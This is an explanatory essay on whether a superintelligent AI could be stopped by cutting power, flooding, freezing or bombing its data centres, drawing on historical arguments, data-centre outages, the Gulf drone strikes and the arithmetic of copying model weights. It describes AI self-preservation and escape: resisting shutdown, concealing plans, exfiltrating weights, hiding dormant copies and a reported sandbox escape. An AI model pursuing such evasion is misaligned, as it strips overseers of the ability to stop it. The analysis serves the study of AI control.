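# Why a superintelligent system might not be stoppable by water, ice, explosions or pulling the plug

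## The proposal to stop a dangerous AI by force

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, including planning, persuasion and hacking. Some researchers fear that such a system could cause a loss of control, in which it acts outside human oversight and its operators cannot readily correct or stop it. A common reply is that the system would still run on machines, which people know how to unplug, flood, freeze or blow up. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. Politicians give it too. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an Axios article, quoted President Trump in September 2026 as saying that "we"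 will "always have something to stop them".

The strongest argument for stopping a dangerous AI by force is that its computation is a physical process. Electric current switches billions of transistors on and off, inside chips that people made, in buildings that people own, on power that people supply. On this view, the system's intelligence doesn't protect it, because the computation stops when the current does. Someone who is bad at chess can still unplug a chess program that beats every living player. Nobody has to work out why the system misbehaved either, which is an advantage because researchers still understand the insides of AI models poorly. Water, fire, cold, explosives and a circuit breaker would all work because each one breaks the hardware or takes away something it needs.

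All of that is true of any single machine. Any flaw in the proposal lies in two assumptions that usually go unstated. The first is that if people can stop each machine, they can stop the whole system. The second is that if they can stop it, they will do so in time.

### What a running AI consists of

A modern AI system is built around a file of model weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. To train a model, developers start with more or less random weights, have a computer predict the next piece of a text, measure how far off the prediction was, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times, then add further rounds that reward the model for doing tasks well. Training runs on accelerators, specialised chips such as GPUs that do many multiplications at once. A leading model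 needs many thousands of these chips for weeks or months.

Running the trained model is a much smaller job. A computer copies the weights from storage into the memory of a comparatively small group of accelerators, turns the user's request into numbers, and multiplies those numbers through the weights to produce the next fragment of text. It adds the fragment to the request and repeats the process. The weights normally stay fixed. Each running copy is an instance, and a company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once, each with its own conversation in memory. Some instances can also use tools. They send commands to a computer, read the results and continue towards a goal without a person approving each step. People call an instance that works this way an agent.

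The accelerators sit in data centres, buildings full of computers with their own power supply, backup power and cooling. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that the most powerful AIs people use on a phone do not run on the phone, so turning it off does not affect them. Axios adds that strong systems run across many computers at once. Their owner can turn off individual servers but cannot shut down the whole system by pulling one plug.

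"The AI" can therefore mean a file, one instance, or a whole population of instances, and force affects each differently. Cutting all power to a data centre ends every instance in it and erases whatever they held in working memory, but the file stays in storage. If somebody wrecked the machines on which a company was training its next model, instances of the present model would keep running in another building.

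An off-switch is any way for people to stop a running system, from a software command to cutting the power. News reports and draft laws call it a "kill switch". MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, already sells a software off-switch that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, according to Axios. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to keep working.

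As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a superintelligence. Even people who think one is close speak of it as on its way. For example, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". The dispute is about whether people could stop such a system by force if somebody built one and it began to act against its operators. Operators can usually switch off today's systems, but that doesn't show they could switch off a superintelligence. Nobody can simply assume, though, that a hypothetical system would survive a flood because it is very intelligent. It would need an actual way to avoid or withstand the water.

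### Turing, Wiener and Good

The idea of pulling the plug is nearly as old as the electronic computer. On 15 May 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk on BBC radio called *Can Digital Computers Think?*. The text survives, but *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that no recording does. Turing asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they did. Even if they could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, humans would as a species feel greatly humbled.

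Readers disagree about whether Turing meant this remark seriously. Russell treats it as a serious worry and says that Turing "did not put much faith" in the power switch. The Oxford University Press blog post *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats it as satire. It says that Turing was making fun of people who feared the machines, and that he went on to say the pig or the rat might supersede humanity too. Each omits parts of the passage that weaken its reading. Russell's quotation leaves out the pig and the rat. The Oxford post reports that Turing thought the prospect "remote" but omits the rest of his sentence, which adds "but not astronomically remote" and admits that the thought can certainly cause anxiety. The post also says Turing signalled irony by citing Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, but that reference comes from a different talk of about the same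 date, and the broadcast doesn't mention Butler.

Turing mentions turning off the power in a clause that begins "even if", while explaining why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. He assumes for the sake of argument that this could work, but gives no opinion on whether it would.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued against the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they made. His evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was modest. It came from checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, could beat the person who had programmed them. But his argument requires only that the machine be faster than its operators, not cleverer. Operators who react too slowly can't stop it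 in time, just as a slow driver can hit a wall with working brakes.

Wiener wrote that human action is feedback action, meaning that people do something, see the result and correct what they do. A working switch is therefore not enough if the information about when to use it comes late. He compared this to the position of a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he can't sense where his limbs are. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles. Nothing prevented him from switching it off, but he learned too late that he should have done so six months earlier.

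The statistician I. J. Good was in favour of building an "ultraintelligent" machine, his term for roughly what people now call superintelligent. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the sentence nearly always leave out this condition, as Gizmodo noted. The condition is odd because it makes control depend on the machine's cooperation, which Good can't assume, rather than on people's ability to cut its power.

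Russell argued that a superintelligent system will already have thought of the off-switch and taken steps against it. It would have reason to do this even if it did not fear death, because being switched off would stop it from achieving whatever objective people gave it. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Russell said that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat the champion Go program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares.

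The comparison with AlphaGo is a strong argument that a superintelligent system would foresee attempts to stop it, but a weaker argument that it could prevent them. AlphaGo plays a game in which it has as many moves as its opponent. A program whose only copy runs on one server in a locked room might foresee being unplugged and have no way to prevent it. What a real system could do would depend on its copies, its network access, the people around it and the time it had, and intelligence alone doesn't provide these.

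### Where pulling the plug works

The proposal works for a system on known servers under the control of the people who want to stop it. For *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall asked Michael Vermeer about this in September 2026. Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, said a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." Cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough. He also thought that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

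Those incidents were serious. In July 2026, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), reached the open internet and used software vulnerabilities to enter the internal systems of the machine-learning company Hugging Face. Vermeer's judgement is one expert's untested opinion, given to a journalist. But Vermeer has worked on worst-case scenarios, and the judgement is consistent with the nature of the hardware.

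He also acknowledged that the tools for isolating a system work only while defenders know where it is running. Doing any of this on a global scale would be, in his words, "an almost impossible thing to do". A company that shuts its system down also interrupts its business and loses ground to competitors, so it has an incentive not to use a switch even where building one is easy.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) reach a similar boundary by considering the electricity supply. A rogue AI is an AI system responsible for a loss of control, and they expect that authorities would most want to cut its power in a middle range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware. That seems right, because the operator can presumably stop the software without cutting the power when the problem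 is milder, and nobody would know where to cut the power if the system were scattered over hardware that can't be identified. Even in the middle range, Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not cut the power both swiftly and lawfully today.

### What a physical stop has to achieve

The person unplugging a cable in Vermeer's example has met a string of conditions without having to think about any of them. The proposal needs all of them to hold for a superintelligence as well:

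1. **Someone notices.** This was Wiener's worry, and his bottle factory wasn't even hiding anything. A smarter-than-human system would have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until a response came too late, If Anyone Builds It argues.
2. **Someone with authority acts.** When a business runs on software with AI built into it, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer gets to press the button, as IT Brew points out. If a private firm declines to stop its own system, Colgan and colleagues think that the realistic route to a shutdown runs through the courts.
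3. **People know every place where the system runs.** Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, warned that AI systems can run on computing power outside American jurisdiction, or on their own with nobody in charge (NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*). She expected emergency shutdowns at various layers to help with some problems and not with others.
4. **The force works on the hardware.** Engineers design data centres to ride out trouble. In two recent events that Colgan and colleagues describe, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they had lost their connection to the grid.
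5. **No copy restarts.** An instance ends when its accelerators lose power, but anyone with the weights and suitable computers can start another.
6. **People can bear the damage.** Unplugging one server costs little. Services that people depend on increasingly run on AI, and an executive at a security company, speaking to IT Brew, likened a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally.

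A stop needs all six conditions to hold, so moderate doubts about each one make success much less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independent of the others. The chance of all six holding would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. The real conditions do depend on one another, so one factor can help or hurt several at once. An operator who keeps good records is more likely to notice trouble and to know which servers to cut off, while a system that hides well makes both less likely.

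With a runaway bottle factory, an item on this list would fail only by accident, whereas the system Russell describes would have a reason to work against every item and would need only one to fail.

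## What water, cold, fire, explosions and power cuts do to a data centre

A data centre is harder to stop than a single computer, because its owner has, for ordinary business reasons, paid engineers to plan for leaks, fires and power failures. But a large hall of accelerators can use as much electricity as a town and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it stops if either the power or the cooling fails.

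How long the system stays stopped depends partly on whether the chips and stored weights survive. A power cut leaves both intact, so the operator can restart the system once the power returns. A fire can ruin both, and then the operator needs other chips and another copy of the weights.

### Water

Pure water barely conducts electricity, but floodwater and water from a fire hose contain salts and dirt that make them conductive enough to do damage. Contacts at different voltages can sit less than a millimetre apart on a circuit board, so a film of dirty water can cause a short circuit between them. This may burn out a component, or it may just trip a protective breaker, which stops the server without further harm. Either can happen within seconds.

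A server that survives getting wet can still fail days or weeks later, as moisture and salts corrode its metal parts. A server that had no power when it got wet has a fair chance of working again once someone has cleaned and dried it.

Many AI servers have liquid running through them. Pumps push treated water, or a similar coolant, through metal plates pressed against the accelerators, and pipes carry the heat out of the building. Some operators lower whole servers into baths of a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. Microsoft kept a sealed container of working servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020. Water has to reach a server's exposed electronics to harm it, and a flood at street level may never reach racks on an upper floor. The flood might do more damage to the pumps, electrical switchgear and generators lower down, which the racks depend on.

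### Cold and overheating

Cold is the least promising of the proposals. Metal wiring conducts better as it gets colder, and transistors leak less current. Hobbyists sometimes cool processors with liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, to run them faster than their rated speed. Cold causes problems for the equipment around the chip. Batteries deliver less power, water pipes freeze and burst, and moisture condenses on cold machines when warm, damp air reaches them, causing short circuits and corrosion.

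A running data centre is also very hard to chill. If it draws 100 megawatts, it gives off close to 100 megawatts of heat, and anyone trying to freeze it would have to remove all of that heat just to keep the temperature from rising. The cooling system already removes this heat, and cold weather makes that easier. CyrusOne's data centre in Aurora, Illinois, for example, offers "free cooling" when the temperature drops below 30 °F (−1 °C), according to Insurance Journal (2025).

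A frost can still stop the machines by causing them to overheat, as happened at that same data centre in late November 2025. The site runs the markets of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. Staff and contractors did not follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, CyrusOne said in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system became overloaded, the first attempts to fix it made the problem worse, and several chillers failed. Temperatures at the site went above 100 °F (38 °C), and on 28 November CME's markets were down for more than 10 hours, although the building never lost power.

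But CyrusOne's technical problems began about 12 hours before the outage, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). The outage presumably took that long partly because the cooling got worse in stages. A complete loss of cooling would act much faster. For a rough estimate, suppose that a rack of accelerators draws 100 kilowatts and has 500 cubic metres of air around it. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree Celsius takes about 1.2 kilojoules, so warming all of it by one degree takes about 600 kilojoules. The rack gives off 100 kilojoules every second, enough to heat the air by a degree every six seconds, or ten degrees a minute. A real room would warm up more slowly because the walls, floor and metal absorb heat too, but the operator would still have only minutes to respond.

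Newer AI hardware shortens that time further because it packs more power into each rack. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* makes this point about the CME outage, and adds that spare chillers give little protection when they all share the same controls, pipes or power feed. Anyone trying to stop a data centre by disabling its cooling would look for that shared part.

Overheating usually stops servers without destroying them, because accelerators slow down as they get too hot and then switch themselves off well before they melt. CME was trading normally again by Sunday evening. It could have resumed sooner, since its disaster plan allowed it to move to another data centre near New York, but the exchange chose not to move because the information it had suggested the outage would be short.

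### Power cuts

By "pulling the plug", most people mean cutting the grid supply, which engineers design data centres to survive. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with control electronics, sits between the grid and the servers. When the grid voltage drops or disappears, the batteries take over almost at once. They typically last for minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. The generators run for as long as they have fuel. Many sites store enough for a day or more, and tankers can bring more.

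Colgan and colleagues, who call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop", rest part of their case on the two events, mentioned earlier, in which backup power kept data centres running. Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, has had at least four events since 2024 in which data centres went over to backup power:

- In July 2024 a high-voltage line failed and about 70 data centres left the grid.
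- In February 2025 another line malfunctioned, and roughly 40 data centres switched to backup power at the same moment. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, reported.
- In the summer of 2025 a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County. The data centres it served used backup power for several days, according to bobgottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, a blog post that cites Virginia's environment department.
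- In July 2026 a line fault in Ashburn caused data centres to switch to backup, and more than 3 gigawatts of demand vanished from the grid almost instantly, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026).

Nobody at these sites had to decide to keep the computers running. The equipment monitors the grid for disturbances, and at many data centres it disconnects automatically and stays disconnected until the supply is steady again. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department also told data centres on the East Coast to run on their backup generators so that households could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

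Disconnecting many data centres at once can also harm the grid. Power plants have to match their output to demand constantly, and too much or too little supply can knock them out. *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, by the blogger alchristie, quotes a passage from Blunt and Hiller's report in which Mike Bryson of PJM, the regional grid operator, discusses the events of 2024 and 2025. Each removed less than 2,000 megawatts of demand, and PJM coped by quickly reducing supply. Bryson asked what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts of demand disappeared at once. A few months later, the Ashburn fault removed more than 3,000 megawatts. An authority that cut off a whole cluster of data centres in an emergency would be causing the same problem deliberately, and would need the grid operator's help to do it safely.

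In future, many data centres may hardly use the grid. The research firm Cleanview counted 46 planned American sites that would generate their own electricity, with a combined capacity of about 56 gigawatts, roughly 30% of the country's planned data centre capacity (Buntz, 2026, *White House wins pledge from tech firms*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is putting $3.4 billion into gas turbines at its own sites (TechRadar, *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*). A utility can't switch off a site like that. But a turbine needs a constant flow of gas, and a site supplied by pipeline probably keeps little in reserve, so closing a valve might stop it sooner than a site running on diesel would empty its tank.

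Backup equipment also breaks. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) described a failure at its own data centre in which the generators started, but a UPS with a blown part didn't switch over to them. All the chillers and water pumps stopped, the room overheated, and staff began shutting computers down. The loss of a transmission line in Virginia did not lead to a shutdown like this.

The reliable way to cut a data centre's power is from inside the site, where people can open the breakers and stop the generators as well. Firefighters seem to have done this at one of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in March 2026, after a drone strike set it on fire. Breached.company's *When the Cloud Burns* (2026) reported that they cut power to the whole site, including the generators. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026)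 also reported that the power was cut because of the fire risk, and that the operator was still waiting for permission to restore it. The firefighters had physical access and the authority to use it, which is enough to shut down a building, but officials may not be able to get that access lawfully in time.

### Fire, and the Daejeon data centre

A fire stops many more machines than it burns. Smoke carries soot and acidic gases into neighbouring rooms, where they short-circuit and corrode circuit boards. Operators also shut down working equipment to protect it or to let firefighters in. Many computer rooms have systems that put out flames with gas, which keeps the equipment dry. But gas works poorly on the lithium-ion batteries that many data centres now use for backup power, because a damaged cell keeps heating itself and can catch fire again.

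On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out on the fifth floor of South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon while workers were replacing lithium batteries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. The fire halted 709 government computer systems. Press reports at the time put the number destroyed at 96, which would mean that more than 600 stopped working without being burned.

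Officials took almost two weeks to work out how many systems the fire had halted. They first counted 647, and corrected the figure to 709 only after restoring N-TOPS, the internal management system they needed for an accurate count, as The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reported. The fire had also knocked out the record of what was running in the building. A plan for stopping an AI could run into the same problem if it assumes that somebody will know which machines the AI is on.

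Recovery was slow even for equipment that the flames had missed. One computer room had to be cleared of dust and did not reopen until 15 days after the fire. The government had restored 193 systems (27.2%) by 9 October and 357 (50.4%) by 17 October. The highest-priority systems came back soonest, with 77.5% of those in the first grade working by then, compared with 40.9% in the fourth. The government planned to move 20 of the remaining systems to another centre in Daegu and aimed to have the others running at Daejeon by 20 November.

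Systems with backups could be rebuilt on other machines. The exception that drew the most attention was G-Drive, an online storage system where civil servants kept their working files, which the fire destroyed. It reportedly held 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the building, because officials considered it too large to copy. Staff reportedly had to piece their work together from files on their own computers, emails and printed documents, so even here some work was recovered because copies happened to exist elsewhere.

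G-Drive is the best example of force working completely, because the fire destroyed both the machines and the only full copy of their data. But model weights take up far less space than G-Drive's data did. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a single drive, so its size is no reason to keep only one copy.

### Explosions, and the strikes on Amazon's data centres

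An explosion immediately stops the machines it hits, usually for good. It also breaks walls, cables and pipes, so it tends to cause fire, water damage, and loss of cooling and power. Data centres are poorly protected against explosions. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) points out that their guards, fences and cameras are there to keep intruders out. The buildings are also too big to hide, and *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that they have addresses that drones can hit.

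In March 2026, after American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian cities, Iran attacked several Gulf states with drones and missiles. The places hit included data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. AWS groups its data centres into 39 regions around the world and divides each region into at least three "availability zones". The zones in a region are separate but within about 100 kilometres of one another, so that if one has a fire or a power failure, the others can take over its work.

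Drones directly struck two of the three zones in the UAE, and another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it, AWS said in Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. The third UAE zone kept running, but according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*, customers couldn't start new virtual servers anywhere in the region on the first day, although those already running in the third zone should have carried on. AWS said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that firefighting caused water damage.

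The explosion itself may have destroyed little computing equipment. The Czech news portal Centrum.cz, describing an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider, reports that 14 racks of servers were out of action and another five affected in the building that took a direct hit. It also reports "significant structural damage", water in the building and a cooling failure. These figures are third-hand and may not cover the whole site. But a large data centre holds hundreds of racks or more, so most of the servers that stopped probably did so because they lost power and cooling.

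AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other parts of the world and send their traffic elsewhere. Those who could do this recovered quickly. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company in the Gulf, moved to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back, Centrum.cz reports. Others had relied on the three zones to back each other up, which failed when two were lost at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) adds that banks, hospitals and government agencies could not move their data to a working region abroad because the law required them to keep it inside the country. Christian also writes of "global disruptions", but the companies he names as affected all operate in the Gulf. Chan described the disruption as localised and limited, unlike earlier AWS software failures that had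 caused outages worldwide.

Repairs to the buildings went badly. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and in April the loss of a second zone there took the whole region offline. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling parts slower and more expensive to bring in. At the end of April, AWS still expected recovery to take several more months.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the backup design could withstand. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* noted that it gave no date for finishing. In late October,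 almost eight months after the first strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that AWS was still replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and would say more about Bahrain in early 2027.

This is strong evidence for the view that force works. A state used drones and missiles to put an entire cloud region out of service, and some of the data stored there is gone. The attackers didn't need to destroy most of the servers to do this.

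The Gulf strikes are weaker evidence that force could stop something able to move. The Bahrain data centres didn't go fully offline until April, weeks after the first strike, and by September most customers in both countries had relocated. A single coordinated attack would have left them less time. But a conventional explosion damages one site at a time (an electromagnetic pulse could affect a much larger area), and any customer with an up-to-date copy in Europe or Asia could restart there even if the Gulf sites were destroyed.

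Future data centres may also be harder to hit. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "soft targets" and that protecting them is possible but expensive. Jammers and nets against drones are the cheaper measures. Air-defence systems and underground construction cost more, and would presumably also make it harder for a government to bomb a data centre it wanted to stop. The UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country instead of building it on one site in Abu Dhabi.

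Careem was running again a day after it moved, while the buildings in Bahrain were still out of service in October. Customers whose only copy was in Bahrain had nothing to restart. An AI system on the same servers would have stopped when the servers did, and could have run again only if someone, or the system itself, had already copied its weights elsewhere.

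## Why destroying the machines may not destroy the system

Like the AWS customers that had a copy of their data elsewhere, an AI system can outlast its machines if its file of weights survives. But the weights hold no record of what a particular instance was doing when the power went out, so a restarted copy could not resume a half-finished plan where the old one stopped unless the old one had saved notes elsewhere. Such notes are mostly text, which takes up almost no space compared with the weights.

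Several copies of a model's weights usually exist before anybody makes a backup. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that developers train a leading model on many chips at once, with instances of the weights spread across them, and save snapshots of the weights during training. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers want governments to be able to halt AI development. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because even an honest developer that had erased every copy might be unable to prove it to a suspicious government.

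Whether the system can be stopped depends more on who holds the copies than on how many there are. If a developer that wants to stop the system holds them all, a fire that destroys the running machines is enough, because the developer won't start another instance. Stopping it is harder if anyone else has a copy. The developer may have published the weights, a thief or an employee may have taken them, or the system may have sent them out itself. If Anyone Builds It argues that a smarter-than-human AI could already have code running elsewhere by the time its operators noticed an escape attempt, perhaps in the data centre of a rogue state.

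### Copying a trillion numbers

Since 29 October 2026, anyone has been able to download the weights of Mistral Large 4, a large model from the French company Mistral AI, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. A copy of its roughly 1.05 trillion weights takes up about 1.05 terabytes at one byte each.

Sending the file over a network means transmitting eight bits for every byte, or 8.4 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, that takes 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. At 100 megabits a second, roughly what a household might have, it takes about 23 hours. These times assume that the connection runs at full speed. A developer can make copying much slower by limiting how fast data can leave the building. At a limit of one megabit a second, the file would take 97 days to send.

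Compression shortens all of these times by storing each weight less precisely, though this can make the model worse. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that Mistral's own compressed version is about 610 gigabytes, and volunteers have made one of about 298 gigabytes. The volunteers' version would take less than seven hours to send at 100 megabits a second.

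### What one copy needs to run

A computer that can store the model's file can't necessarily run it. Mistral Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, which reduces the number of calculations. But it uses different groups of weights for different fragments, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory it can read quickly. An ordinary gaming computer, with 16 to 32 gigabytes of main memory, has far too little to hold them.

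All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight GPUs, according to news.at. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs to run the 610-gigabyte version, and that no current Mac has enough memory for it. But Spider's Web reports that the model has run on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, producing about 15 tokens (short fragments of text) a second. Both can be true, because the more heavily compressed versions fit on that machine. Lautier notes that nobody has published measurements of how much ability the model loses in those versions.

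Mistral used far more hardware to train the model, 3,800 Nvidia chips according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). The same hardware could run 475 copies at once if each needs eight similar chips, or 950 if each needs four. According to Barnett, leading models may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

Far more sites can therefore run such a model than can train one. Few buildings can hold the thousands of closely linked chips that training needs, but a university, a bank or a small cloud company could run the finished model on one suitable server. Bombing the training sites would delay the next model but leave many places where the present one could run.

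Destroying the large data centres would also leave much less computing power. Barnett acknowledges that relatively few of them hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance. If they were gone, a surviving copy might still have its eight chips, but thousands of other copies could no longer work beside it. An AI that needs huge numbers of copies to be dangerous is easier to stop by force than one that is dangerous on a single server.

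Nobody knows how large a superintelligence would be. It might need a thousand chips for each instance, which would rule out nearly all small sites. Or it might need less hardware than present models, and If Anyone Builds It suggests that an escaped AI could work out how to run much smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. Training, at least, has been needing less hardware over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation required to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year.

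### The arithmetic of removing every copy

Engineers try to design services so that no single part's failure stops the whole service. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that this makes a system harder to unplug because people have to find and disable every part that could keep it going.

A single surviving copy is enough for the system to start again, so the authorities would have to destroy every one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have a 95% chance of finding and destroying any given copy, and that the outcome for one copy doesn't affect the others. The chance of destroying all of 10 copies is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. For 100 copies it is 0.95^100, or about 0.006, even though only five would survive on average. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, the authorities would need a success rate of about 99.95% for each copy.

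This assumes that the surviving copies can't multiply. If they can, the outcome depends on b, the average rate at which each copy produces another, and d, the rate at which the authorities remove each copy. A given copy is removed before it duplicates with probability d/(b + d), and duplicates first with probability b/(b + d).

Call q the chance that a copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. If removal comes first, they have disappeared already. If duplication comes first, there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which happens with probability q². Putting the two cases together gives:

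q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. When b is greater than d, the chance of elimination is d/b if the system starts with one copy and (d/b)^n if it starts with n copies. If copying is twice as fast as removal, the authorities have a 50% chance of eliminating a system that starts with one copy and about a 0.1% chance if it starts with ten. Even if removal is 90% as fast as copying, the chance is about 35% for ten copies and 0.003% for a hundred.

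The same calculation also gives a reason for optimism. If the authorities remove copies at least as fast as new ones appear, q equals 1, so the copies eventually die out however many there were at the start, and the authorities don't need to find them all in one sweep. Even if removal is slower than copying, the authorities' chances are much better if they start while there are few copies.

Even if the copies eventually die out, that can take a long time. Suppose each copy makes another once a month on average, and the authorities remove each one at a rate of two a month. The expected number of copies then falls by about 63% a month, so going from a hundred to one takes about 4.6 months, and a dangerous system could do a lot in that time.

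The formula also assumes that there is always somewhere for another copy to run. That is reasonable for the first few copies of a model that needs eight GPUs, but less so as they multiply. Later copies have to compete with paying customers for scarce chips or break into better-defended machines, so b falls. A real population of copies would stop growing at some point, possibly while it was still small.

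#### Copies that fall together, and copies that hide

In practice, copies would not be independent, which can help the authorities a great deal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications or infrastructure. The same is true of copies of an AI. If a hundred copies run on servers rented through one account at one cloud company, the company can stop them all by closing the account.

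Suppose there is a 50% chance that investigators find a record listing every copy and can remove them all. Otherwise, they have a 90% chance of removing each copy. The average removal rate is still 95%, as in the first example, but the chance of removing all hundred copies rises from 0.6% to about 50%. A shared weakness can also help investigators remove copies faster than the system makes them, because one discovery might let them remove most of the copies at once, before the survivors could replace them.

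Deliberately hiding even one copy can greatly reduce the chance of removing them all. Suppose the authorities have a 99% chance of removing each of 99 copies, but only a 10% chance of removing the last one, which is on a disconnected drive in a country that refuses to cooperate. Their chance of removing all 100 is then less than 4%. However good they are at finding the rest, their overall chance can't be higher than their chance of removing the best-hidden copy.

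But a copy on a disconnected drive isn't running, so it can't do anything, including make more copies, until a person or another program starts it. A running copy that keeps its network traffic low to avoid attention will presumably also spread more slowly. A system acting to preserve itself would have to trade safety against growth, perhaps by keeping a few dormant copies as backups while others ran.

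### The comparison with computer worms

Copies of a computer worm called Conficker survived a serious attempt to remove them. A worm is a program that spreads from one machine to another without anyone having to open a file. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw it first used. Security companies, researchers and internet authorities worked together to take control of internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. Years later, hundreds of thousands of computers still carried the worm.

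Conficker survived mainly because people neglected to remove it. Many owners of infected machines didn't know or didn't care, and no authority could go into every home and office to clean them. The owners also had little reason to hurry, because the worm no longer did much. They would presumably have tried harder against an AI that was visibly causing a disaster. The worm's survival also did its makers little good, because defenders had cut them off from most of the machines.

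Mistral Large 4 is also millions of times larger than Conficker, which took up a few hundred kilobytes at most. The worm could run unnoticed on almost any Windows computer that lacked the fix, including old and slow ones. A frontier model needs expensive chips that somebody is probably already using, and whoever pays for them would have a good chance of noticing that they were running something else. This makes a frontier model much easier to eradicate than a worm, at least while models stay this large.

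The Conficker worm could do only what its creators had programmed, and they had to release new versions to get round the defenders. A capable AI might be able to find new flaws and change its methods by itself. It could also write and release small programs that would spread like worms and look for suitable hardware.

*Can't we just unplug it?* compares replicating systems with wildfires, invasive species and computer viruses. People often stop wildfires by letting them run out of fuel, and they learn to live with some invasive species. A large AI model needs chips as a fire needs fuel, and those chips are much scarcer than the ordinary PCs that the Conficker worm infected.

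### Finding the copies

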